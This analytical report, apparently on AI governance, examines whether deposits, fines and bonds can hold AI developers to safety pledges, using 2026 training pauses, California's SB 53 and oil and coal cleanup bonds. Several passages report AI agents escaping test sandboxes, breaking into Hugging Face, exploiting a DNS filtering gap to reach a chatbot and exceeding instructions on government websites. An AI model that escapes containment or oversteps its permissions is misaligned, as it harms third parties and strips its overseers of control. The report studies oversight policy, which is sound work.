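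Karnofsky objects that editing is not as easy as this implies, since version 3.0 took him about a year of work. He wants some friction, but less than he met. Although that major rewrite took substantial effort inside the company, the four revisions between April and July 2026 show that smaller changes can be quick, and a small change, such as redefining a threshold, can have large effects.

A developer can also get around collateral by editing its pledge. In the earlier numerical example, keeping the pledge costs 100 and a deposit of 139 is just enough to deter a breach. If the developer can weaken the pledge first and loses only 30 in trust by doing so, it saves 70 and keeps its deposit, because it has not committed a breach. A deposit ten times as large would make no difference, because the developer would never forfeit it. The deposit has to apply to the pledge as it was worded on the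 day the developer paid, and any later weakening has to count as a breach unless an independent party has agreed to it.

Anthropic would probably object that a fixed text could bind it to a mistake, and its experience with ambiguous thresholds gives that objection some force. A time limit would reduce the problem. A developer could promise for one year to keep safeguards it already has, as Anthropic now does with ASL-3, and back that promise with a deposit without predicting what AI will be able to do in five years.

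## Delays that OpenAI and Anthropic accepted in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, arguing that if a careful company stopped alone, careless ones would simply take the lead. Within nine months, OpenAI had paused some of its training twice, and Anthropic had postponed training its next model. Neither company had posted collateral, so these delays are evidence of how much a leading developer will give up without it.

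The delays affected different stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text and other data. In reinforcement learning (RL), it then attempts tasks and receives rewards for success.

| | OpenAI, August | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Two weeks, longer for some work | September 20 to October 1 | At least six weeks, from November to January |
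| What stopped | RL on the latest models intended for release | Training, evaluation and internal tool use by the latest models | Pretraining of the next model |
| What continued | Smaller training runs, existing products | ChatGPT and the service for outside developers | Other research, existing products |
| Did a published pledge require it? | Partly | Partly | Apparently not |

### OpenAI's August pause

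In July, OpenAI models escaped the sealed-off computing environment where they were being tested and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On August 7, OpenAI concluded that a different model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking ability in OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI announced on August 18 that it had paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned RL run was still on hold so it could first study the models' behavior in smaller runs. Many Astra jobs also had to wait for a move to more secure systems.

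The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards for a Critical model during development as well as before release. It also required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified safeguards good enough for that level. In August, OpenAI had said only that Astra might be Critical, so the duty to halt arguably did not yet apply. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on September 1, after further tests. By then, OpenAI had specified stricter isolation and monitoring for Astra. These measures could satisfy the framework if they were good enough, and OpenAI was responsible for judging whether they were.

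The framework therefore explains most of the restrictions on Astra but not the wider pause, which also covered other models. OpenAI acted before the Critical rating was certain and did not announce that it was invoking its escape clause. Of these cases, this one comes closest to an if-then commitment working as intended. But Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework, so the pledge that Astra had triggered might not apply to the next model in the same way.

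OpenAI had launched Astra by September 11, less than four weeks after announcing the pause.

### OpenAI's September pause

On September 20, an AI agent in an OpenAI training sandbox found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and used it to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Beijing newspaper 北京商报. OpenAI considered the incident less serious than the earlier ones but still stopped training and evaluating its most capable models.

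OpenAI disclosed the training pause on September 25, hours after it revealed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites over the summer. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*), which left OpenAI to decide when it had met the condition. After the pause ended on October 1, frontier training ran without live internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

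Under a rule that OpenAI had published in August, staff are expected to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert about it is a false alarm. That would justify stopping one run, but OpenAI stopped all training of its most capable models. Astra's Critical rating gave it a further reason to pause, since an agent had just defeated one of the safeguards that the framework required during development. But the framework did not clearly require so broad a pause, and OpenAI went further by abandoning the affected run and planning a new one with more alignment work.

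OpenAI also delayed the release of a finished product, GPT-6.1 Astra, on September 28. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks but was too prone to unauthorized behavior. The company's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

### Anthropic's delay

In August, Anthropic said that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, but a month later its chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. But the only step Anthropic committed to taking alone was to give outside evaluators roughly the same access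 as its own employees.

Anthropic's delay came with a second essay, on November 30. The company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models to safety projects.

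No published pledge seems to have required Anthropic's delay. Amodei cited neither of the two scenarios in which the company still promises to pause. One of them requires a clear lead, which is hard to reconcile with his description of American developers as rarely more than a few months apart. Part of Anthropic's safety policy was reportedly activated in November, which leaves some doubt, but by Amodei's account the company chose the delay freely.

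Anthropic's six-week delay is hard to reconcile with its February argument, because the company was now slowing down alone in a close race. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable." The two positions are compatible if six weeks is too short for Anthropic to lose its place in the race.

### How six weeks becomes two or three days

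The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, used a model of AI development to estimate the delay's effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

The estimate is small because Anthropic delayed a training run, not its research. People and existing AI systems can keep looking for better training methods during the delay, losing only the additional speed that the new model would have given them. If, for illustration, research goes 6 percent slower without that model, the loss over 42 days is about two and a half days of progress. When pretraining starts, it can also use whatever the researchers discovered in the meantime.

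*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself warned that developers could respond to limits on pretraining by getting more out of reinforcement learning (RL) or by working on better training methods. Lorica gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which predicted text about equally well after pretraining but had capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the difference coming from RL.

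Amodei's essay also promises that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future models. This promise is less conspicuous than the six-week delay but may matter more, because it applies to every new model. Lifland estimates that keeping it throughout the period when AI takes over AI research would postpone full automation of that research by about two weeks, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

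These measures still fall well short of what Amodei wanted. In September he wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model and finds that a 14-day wait postpones superintelligence by 37 days. According to *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), gaining about a year would require developers to cap the share of compute that goes to improving capabilities at 15 percent from January 2027.

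All these estimates come from one family of models and depend on how much AI speeds up research, which is hard to measure. The AI Futures Project also wants a far longer pause, so it has little reason to be impressed by a short one. A delay can also have benefits besides the days gained. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the next model could be safer even if it arrives only slightly later.

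### What the delays cost

OpenAI wrote in August that its security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research," but gave no figure. A rough upper estimate for September is nearly $1 billion in wasted compute. This assumes that OpenAI put 64 percent of the $50 billion it expected to spend on compute in 2026 into improving capabilities, the same share as in Larsen and Dean's example of a developer, and that all of that compute stood idle for 11 days.

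The true figure was probably much lower, because the pause covered only the most capable models and OpenAI had other uses for the chips. Earlier that month it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because it was short of compute, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). But the estimate leaves out the abandoned training run and any sales lost while GPT-6.1 Astra was on hold.

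For Anthropic, the main drawback is that its next model may reach customers six weeks late. If it leads its nearest rival by three months, the delay would halve that lead. But the company can spend the time improving models it has already pretrained. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had just reached the point in its normal cycle when it would turn to that work anyway. Outsiders would need its earlier training schedule to tell. Moving 100 specialists to safety work is harder to explain as routine.

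OpenAI's troubles may also have reduced how much ground Anthropic lost by delaying. Another commenter noted that OpenAI had lost about as much time that autumn. A company loses less ground by slowing down after its main rival has than by slowing down first.

### Why they held back

Concern about risk explains the timing of OpenAI's pauses well, since each followed a specific containment failure and the company changed its systems before resuming. That concern also fits the decision to scrap the September run, which OpenAI could have continued after closing the gap. Anthropic had no such incident in November, so the evidence about its motives depends more on Amodei's word.

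Staff pressure was probably important at OpenAI. Several senior people in safety and ethics had recently left, including the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if there had been no pause. At a staff meeting in September, after resignations and public warnings from former researchers, Sam Altman discussed pausing jointly with rival companies. Departures count toward R when a company breaks a pledge, but they can also hurt a company that ignores a danger no pledge covers.

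Amodei describes the same force at Anthropic. When recruits choose the company for some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the employers they turned down why, and he says those employers then take more interest in the practice. This suggests the delay could help Anthropic hire. Holden Karnofsky feared the opposite in February, but he was thinking of a longer pause, which might well put recruits off.

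Fear of regulation is a weaker explanation. Lawmakers were pressing developers to slow down, but President Trump had just said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes." OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives met Trump. This was good publicity, but he was unlikely to have punished a release. Amodei was asking for regulation and presented Anthropic's delay as a demonstration of the rules he wanted, though a company may do that partly to influence which rules it gets.

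In August both companies were preparing to sell shares, so they had reason to look responsible to investors. But Anthropic announced its delay less than two weeks after its stock market debut, too late to help the sale, which counts against this motive in its case. Karpf (2026) had complained in September, in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that Amodei was very worried about AI but not worried enough to postpone the share sale.

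The most convincing explanation for the form of Anthropic's delay is that it meant giving up little, though this may not explain why the company delayed at all. Putting off pretraining while continuing research would make sense if Anthropic wanted to reduce risk with as little sacrifice as possible, but it would make equal sense if the company wanted to look careful. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic sometimes makes a near-term sacrifice to do the right thing and sometimes does not.

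### Competition limits restraint but does not rule it out

The strong version of the claim, that competition makes restraint impossible, is wrong, because each company held back without the other agreeing to do the same. In August OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold even though Anthropic had just said that it saw no need to pause, and Anthropic later delayed its own model without a promise from OpenAI.

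OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses lasted days or weeks, while the leading developers are a few months apart, and both companies kept selling their products throughout. Accepting a delay shows that a company thought the benefits, including lower risk, were worth at least the cost. If the delay cost $100 million, that is little evidence of whether the company would accept one costing $10 billion. OpenAI argues that a developer holding back alone can fall behind, and it has proposed common limits, but chatbot subscribers have already sued several developers over their public support for a slowdown.

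The companies also kept control over when their delays would end. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford University welcomed OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra but said such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. Anthropic's embedded evaluators could at least confirm whether pretraining waits until January. Amodei's model for these evaluators is bank supervisors, but Karpf objects that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. If Anthropic started early, its evaluators could report it, but the company would forfeit nothing.

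## California's law that fines developers for breaking their own frameworks

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, lets large AI developers write their own safety frameworks but legally requires them to follow what they write. Since January 1, 2026, the state has been able to fine developers that break their frameworks, so F in the model is no longer zero.

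### What the law requires

The act, reprinted in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a "frontier model," meaning a general-purpose model that takes more than 10^26 computing operations to train, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Only "large" frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, must have a framework, and only they can be fined.

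A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaping control.

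The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects. These include which capabilities it treats as dangerous, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it handles risks from models that only its own staff use. The act does not specify where any threshold should be set or require a pause.

A developer must review its framework every year and may change it at any time. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Nobody has to approve the change, and the act sets no standard for the justification. Anthropic's voluntary policy is stricter on timing because it requires the company to publish a new version by the day it takes effect.

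A large developer must also publish a report by the time it releases each new frontier model. The report summarizes the developer's risk assessments and the other steps it took to follow its framework. Google's three-week delay in publishing the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro would have been hard to defend under this rule. The act exempts models shared mainly for development or evaluation, but Google had made this one available to the public.

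Only the state's Attorney General can sue for a penalty. A court sets the amount based on severity, up to $1 million per violation. The same cap applies to missing documents, unreported incidents, false statements about compliance, and breaches of the developer's own framework.

### What a $1 million fine adds

Gallagher compared the cap with Anthropic's revenue, which was then approaching $20 billion a year. In its November securities filing, Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone, or about $1 million every eight minutes.

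It is more important to compare the fine with c, the cost of keeping the promise. Suppose a developer of that size must delay a new model by two weeks to finish a safeguard, and the model would have raised its revenue by 5 percent. The delay costs about $130 million in sales. With q at 0.5, a fine of $1 million adds $500,000 to the expected cost of a breach. The developer will keep its promise only if it also expects a breach to cost it at least $129.5 million in lost trust, staff and customers.

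The fine comes much closer to being large enough to deter developers from breaking paperwork commitments. In the earlier example of a late framework, a deposit of a little over $1.1 million was enough. The maximum fine is only slightly less, and a small loss of reputation would make up the difference. However, a court might well treat a late document as a minor violation and impose a fraction of the maximum.

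The value of q is doubtful too. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation points out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the act provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state has to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and its own suspicions. But developers may not punish employees who work on these risks if they report a violation to the Attorney General, or make them sign contracts that forbid such reports. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel. Those protections might have helped the OpenAI employees who feared for their jobs and shares when they spoke about computing power. In February 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta was also building an AI accountability program, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026).

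Incident reports could also alert the state when a developer breaks its framework, but the duty to file them is narrow. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, the state said the hack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Developers generally have to report only incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if the deception materially raises the risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* notes that nobody in government can therefore say how often other companies' models have escaped.

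In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53, which it had once opposed, to models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It had a commercial reason as well as a safety one, because the law would also require its competitors to monitor such models.

### When a small fine can still matter

Fines for repeated violations could add up, but slowly. In the example of the two-week delay, it would take 260 violations, each with a 50 percent chance of a full fine, for the expected fines alone to match the $130 million. SB 53 does not specify how to count violations. If a developer releases a model without a required safeguard and leaves it on sale for 90 days, a court might find one violation or 90.

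Covering up a breach can add another violation. The report that accompanies a model must summarize the steps the developer took to follow its framework. A developer that skipped a step can admit this in the report, which gives the state evidence of the breach, or make a misleading statement, which is a further violation. The act excuses statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances.

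A lawsuit would probably hurt a developer more than the fine. The Attorney General could demand internal messages and test results, and could question employees under oath. SB 53 lets developers black out sensitive passages in published documents, but they must keep the originals for five years. This evidence could establish a developer's means and motives, which outsiders have had to guess at.

Publicity would follow, and anyone injured by an AI model could try to use the findings in their own lawsuit. In the model, these losses are part of R. A company might pay far more than $1 million, or agree to change its practices, to settle before its records became public. This gives the Attorney General more bargaining power than the cap alone would provide, but only if companies believe the state will sue.

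### The first allegation

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. Within days, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the misalignment safeguards that the framework required at that level. These safeguards are meant to catch a model that deceives its developer, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) described the dispute as a possible first test of SB 53.

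OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report published with the model. It read the framework as requiring the safeguards only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. Its tests and internal safety advisers had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex.

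Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and saw no ambiguity. Gallagher reports that Mowshowitz and another critic, Steven Adler, reached the same conclusion. The Midas Project also questioned the test results, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute measures.

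OpenAI and its critics disagree about whether its framework required extra safeguards for this release. If OpenAI is right that it didn't, there was no default. If the critics are right, the default could well have been strategic, since OpenAI was trying to regain the lead in AI coding and could have delayed the release. No public evidence shows how OpenAI's staff read the framework before they had a finished model to sell. Internal messages from the months before the release would be the best evidence. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, but SB 53 has no provision on whether they should treat a framework that way.

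The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and it does not appear to have taken any public action on the allegation since. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, raised the issue again after the Hugging Face hack. He argued in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) that the models responsible clearly had long-range autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were now. His question is fair for the later models, but his argument does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability in February.

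Bonta opened an investigation into the hack itself, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report. He said he was watching whether AI companies complied with state laws on consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights. He also has a binding agreement with OpenAI, signed when the company restructured in 2025, that includes security commitments. Unlike a published policy, that agreement has another party who can enforce it.

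### Promising less

Johnston called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. A company may adopt any plan it likes and change it as needed, as long as it follows the current version and is honest about it. OpenAI could have avoided the argument by rewriting the disputed sentence before the release and publishing a reason within 30 days. The act punishes a company for breaking its framework but not for weakening it, so a company that fears a lawsuit can promise less by amending the framework when a requirement becomes inconvenient, writing a modest one from the start, or keeping its more ambitious promises in a separate document.

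Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the act and similar rules elsewhere. It wrote that its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy "will remain our voluntary safety policy." Two months later, the company withdrew its commitment to pause. That commitment was in the voluntary policy, so withdrawing it did not weaken the framework that California can enforce.

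OpenAI did the same in May 2026. It describes its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under SB 53, built to meet "baseline legal requirements." OpenAI (2026) said in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework still guides how it manages the most serious risks and includes practices that go beyond the law. Nolan had described the Preparedness Framework's commitments as legally binding in February, but by July she was calling the framework voluntary. OpenAI's promise to halt development of a "Critical" model is in the Preparedness Framework, so California may be unable to enforce it unless the Frontier Governance Framework repeats it.

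Gallagher considers Anthropic's compliance framework much thinner than its voluntary policy because it defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. According to Williams and Freund, however, the framework covers radiological and nuclear risks and cyber operations, which Anthropic dropped from the voluntary policy in February. This wider coverage does little to make up for the lack of firm obligations if the aim is to hold a company to a promise it has reason to break.

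It is reasonable to let a company keep its voluntary safety policy separate from its legally enforceable framework. If everything a company wrote about safety became enforceable, its lawyers would probably remove anything it might fail to achieve, and the public would lose ambitious goals that still influence the company's staff. The law also applies to the voluntary policy in part, because SB 53 forbids materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, whichever document they concern. A company could be fined for secretly breaking its voluntary policy while claiming to follow it, but not for breaking it openly.

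A $1 million cap on fines seems too low to make a company very cautious. If a company thinks there is a 20 percent chance that it will want to break a promise, and a 50 percent chance of a full fine if it does, putting the promise in the legal document costs it $100,000 on average. OpenAI and Anthropic may have worried more about discovery and publicity than about the fine. But their use of a second document is weak evidence of what they feared, because it takes little work to write one and companies often separate legal obligations from other policies anyway.

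SB 53 also does little about competition, because it holds each developer only to the framework that developer wrote. A developer with a demanding framework can lose sales to one with a lax framework even though both obey the law. Gallagher would have an independent body write the standards, as one does for American accounting. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later joined OpenAI, has argued that the technology changes too fast for policymakers to prescribe best practices, and that the act's flexibility is a strength.

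### Penalties in New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. The EU AI Act requires the makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks. They can show that they comply by following a code of practice that calls for a safety framework.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models |
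|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who enforces it | State Attorney General | State Attorney General | European Commission |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Duties began in August 2025, power to fine in August 2026 |

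Only the European fine rises with the developer's revenue. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum would be $600 million. A 22 percent chance of paying that would outweigh the $130 million cost of delay in the earlier example, but New York's $3 million fine would not, even if it were certain. The Commission can also order a model off the European market, which could cost the developer more than the fine. But the Commission may impose much less than the maximum, and it would have to show that the developer had failed in a duty under the EU act, because breaking its own framework is not in itself an offense.

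Illinois has also enacted a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), but Congress could override all three state laws. SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt them. Gallagher notes that the White House proposal included no federal requirement for safety frameworks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes replacing the patchwork of state laws as a stated federal goal.

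A federal law would not necessarily end the duty to follow a framework. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, in June OpenAI proposed writing the substance of the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law, and two members of Congress, one from each party, circulated their own draft. In November, Ziosi (2026) was still advising California, in *Trust but Verify*, on how to implement SB 53, and described the federal government as grappling with the same questions. Until Congress decides, a developer has some reason to discount even the small fines it faces, since a federal law could abolish them before a case reaches judgment.

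## Cleanup bonds for mines and oil wells

Cleanup bonds for mines and oil wells provide the fullest field evidence on whether collateral changes behavior. Regulators usually require this collateral before a company starts digging or drilling, whereas California can fine an AI developer only after a breach. The federal government set some of its minimum bonds for oil companies on public land as early as 1951.

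### Profits come first and the cleanup later

A well stops earning money when it stops producing, and the operator then has to plug it, usually with cement, to keep gas and polluted water from leaking out. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) puts the typical cost at $20,000 to $180,000. By the time the well needs plugging, the owners may have taken out the profits and left a judgment-proof company behind. A well whose operator has disappeared or stopped complying is called an orphan well, and the public usually pays to plug it. Coal companies likewise sell the coal before they finish restoring the land.

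Regulators accept several kinds of security against this, and they differ in who loses money when a company walks away.

| Instrument | Who pays if the company doesn't clean up | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cash or a bank's letter of credit | The company, or its bank, which then bills the company | Ties up money or credit that the company could use elsewhere |
| Surety bond | An insurer, up to a fixed sum, which then pursues the company | Deters little if the insurer neither screens the company nor recovers the loss |
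| Pooled fund | All companies in the industry, through fees | A company that defaults spreads the cost over its competitors |
| Self-bond | The company itself | Worthless if the company has no money |

A self-bond is an unsecured pledge under another name. The regulator checks the company's finances and, if they look healthy, takes its word.

### Texas made every driller post a bond

In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring all oil and gas operators to post bonds. A 1991 requirement had been only partial. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used the new rule's gradual introduction to measure its effects. Operators renew their licenses once a year, in a month the state assigns, and each had to post a bond at its first renewal from March 2002 onward. For a year, some operators had bonds and others did not, depending only on their renewal month. Boomhower's online appendix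 reports no significant difference in output or number of leases between firms assigned to different months.

Many small producers left the industry. Among firms that had been producing since before 1997, 14.9 percent left in the year the rule took effect, compared with 9.2 percent the year before and 5.5 percent the year after. Among the smallest fifth of firms, which each earned less than about $27,000 a year, 28.3 percent left. Among the largest fifth, 7.1 percent left, almost the same as the year before. After adjusting for oil prices and other factors, Boomhower attributed about 5 to 7 percentage points of the overall exit rate to the bond requirement.

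Boomhower also compared each firm's output before and after it became bonded and found a drop of about 5 percent among the smallest 80 percent of firms. License renewals in other years had no measurable effect. Among the smallest 60 percent of firms, 15.6 percent of leases got a new operator in the year the firms became bonded, compared with 9 percent in adjacent years, and the extra transfers clustered in the weeks around the deadline. Most of the production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. Some high-cost production stopped altogether, and Boomhower argues that this production may have cost society more than it was worth.

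Environmental damage fell by much more than output. Departing firms orphaned about 16 wells a month before the requirement and about 3 a month afterward. Violations of water-protection rules per lease fell by about 23 percent. Blowouts, in which a well releases oil or gas uncontrollably, fell by 69 percent relative to the number of active drilling rigs, or 51 percent when Boomhower used neighboring Louisiana as a comparison. The blowout result is harder to interpret because the records often don't identify the operator, so it is unclear whether the small firms were responsible for the improvement.

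### Better behavior or fewer bad firms?

A bond can reduce harm by giving a company a reason to behave well, or by driving out companies that would have behaved badly. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) notes that both happened in Texas, where practices improved and the small drillers with the worst records left the market. Insurers set their prices partly on a driller's finances and safety record, so a bad operator would have found a bond expensive.

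Boomhower counts orphan wells per lease among firms that left the industry, so the rate would not fall just because the industry shrank. It fell from about 0.08 to 0.025. But every firm that left after February 2003 had already obtained a bond, and the least reliable firms may have quit the year before because they couldn't get one. Some of the drop could therefore be because those firms were already gone.

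Boomhower measured the decline in violations from June 2001, when the law passed, nine months before anyone had to post a bond under it. Any improvement in those months probably came from firms changing their behavior, since the main wave of exits had not begun. But the estimate covers the five years after the law passed, so it also includes the effect of the worst firms leaving.

Whether an operator reformed or a better one bought its wells hardly matters for Texas, because the wells are equally safe either way, but it matters more for AI. The richest drillers, which could already pay for the damage they caused, showed no meaningful change in violations. The leading AI developers are similarly wealthy, but they face far smaller penalties for breaking a safety pledge than drillers face for polluting groundwater. Boomhower's study is strong evidence that bonds work on companies too poor to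 be worth suing, but it doesn't test whether a bond would deter a rich company that defaults because the legal penalties are small.

### Coal companies that guaranteed themselves

Federal surface mining law requires coal companies to restore the land and to provide financial security, but it lets each state decide whether to accept self-bonds. The three largest American coal companies, Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy, filed for bankruptcy between August 2015 and April 2016. WORC, a network of citizens' groups in western states, calculated that together they had $2.3 billion of self-bonds. HeraldNet's *Coal bankruptcies may leave taxpayers paying for clean up* reports that Peabody alone had nearly $1.4 billion.

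Insurance Journal (2016) gave a higher total for the three companies, roughly $3.6 billion, citing their securities filings. But The Nation's *Big Coal Is Bankrupt. Who Will Pay to Clean Up Its Mess?* gives the same sum for coal companies nationwide, and Earth Track's *Self-Bonding in an Era of Coal Bankruptcy* counts $3.86 billion nationwide, of which bankrupt companies held $2.4 billion. The lower figure for the three companies is probably closer to the truth.

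Wyoming, which had accepted a large share of these self-bonds, made deals with Alpha and Arch in bankruptcy court. Alpha had guaranteed about $411 million of cleanup in the state, and Arch about $486 million. Wyoming settled for priority claims of $61 million and $75 million, about 15 percent of each guarantee. These claims gave the state the right to be paid before other creditors, but it received no cash at the time.

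Arch and Peabody kept mining while they reorganized and then replaced their self-bonds with surety bonds, so taxpayers did not have to pay for the cleanup. But this outcome depended on the companies' recovery. If they had shut down, Wyoming would have had a small claim on their remaining assets.

These companies were at risk of defaulting because they could not pay for restoration. The coal market had collapsed, and nothing suggests that they went bankrupt to avoid restoring land. A self-bond fails in this situation because the company's guarantee loses its value just as the company loses the means to do the work. A regulator also has trouble demanding real security once a company is in difficulty, since the demand may push the company into liquidation and leave the land with no owner able to restore it.

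Bankruptcy law gives cleanup duties some protection, but if a company has no money left, regulators may simply be "first in line when there is nothing there," as an expert told DeSmog. Rob Schuwerk of Carbon Tracker, a financial think tank, pointed out in the same article that states have the most bargaining power before they grant a permit. A safety regulator would likewise have more bargaining power before a model is released, since a developer that needs permission to release a model has more reason to pay a deposit than one already selling it.

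In 2018 GAO, the federal government's audit office, called for an end to self-bonding. The mining law explicitly allows the practice, so Congress would have to amend the law to end it. GAO reported that Congress had not done so as of February 2026.

Even real collateral can be far too small. Coal companies that self-insure against miners' black lung claims must post security with the government. The Columbian reports that Alpha and two other companies posted a combined $27.4 million before they went bankrupt. Coal bankruptcies shifted $865 million of these liabilities to a public fund.

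### Federal bonds worth 3 percent of the cleanup

The Bureau of Land Management (BLM), which leases public land to oil companies, has required bonds for decades, but the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that their average value was $2,122 per well in 2018, slightly lower than in 2008. Taxpayers for Common Sense (2026), a budget watchdog, compares that with an average cleanup cost of $71,000. At those averages, an operator would save almost $69,000 per well by forfeiting the bond, so only fear of other consequences would give it a reason to plug the well. GAO's 2019 report estimated the price of a low-cost cleanup at $20,000, and 84 percent of the bonds, covering 99.5 percent of the wells, were too small to pay for even that.

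Inflation explains part of the gap. The BLM set its minimum bond for a single lease at $10,000 in 1960, and its minimum for all of an operator's leases in one state at $25,000 in 1951. GAO's *Oil and Gas* puts these at about $66,000 and $198,000 in 2018 dollars.

The other cause was the blanket bond, which covers any number of wells. A $25,000 statewide bond provides $2,500 per well for an operator with 10 wells and $250 per well for one with 100. Once the company has posted the bond, drilling another well adds a cleanup obligation but no collateral. In 2024, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, the average nationwide bond covered 295 wells and provided $671 per well. BLM offices could ask for more, but Northern Wyoming Daily News (2019) reported that they seldom did.

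The BLM's 2024 rule raised the minimum bond to $150,000 for a lease and $500,000 for all of an operator's leases in a state, and it abolished nationwide bonds. This was a large improvement, but the statewide minimum still covers cleanup of only seven average wells. An operator with 100 wells in a state could post $5,000 per well.

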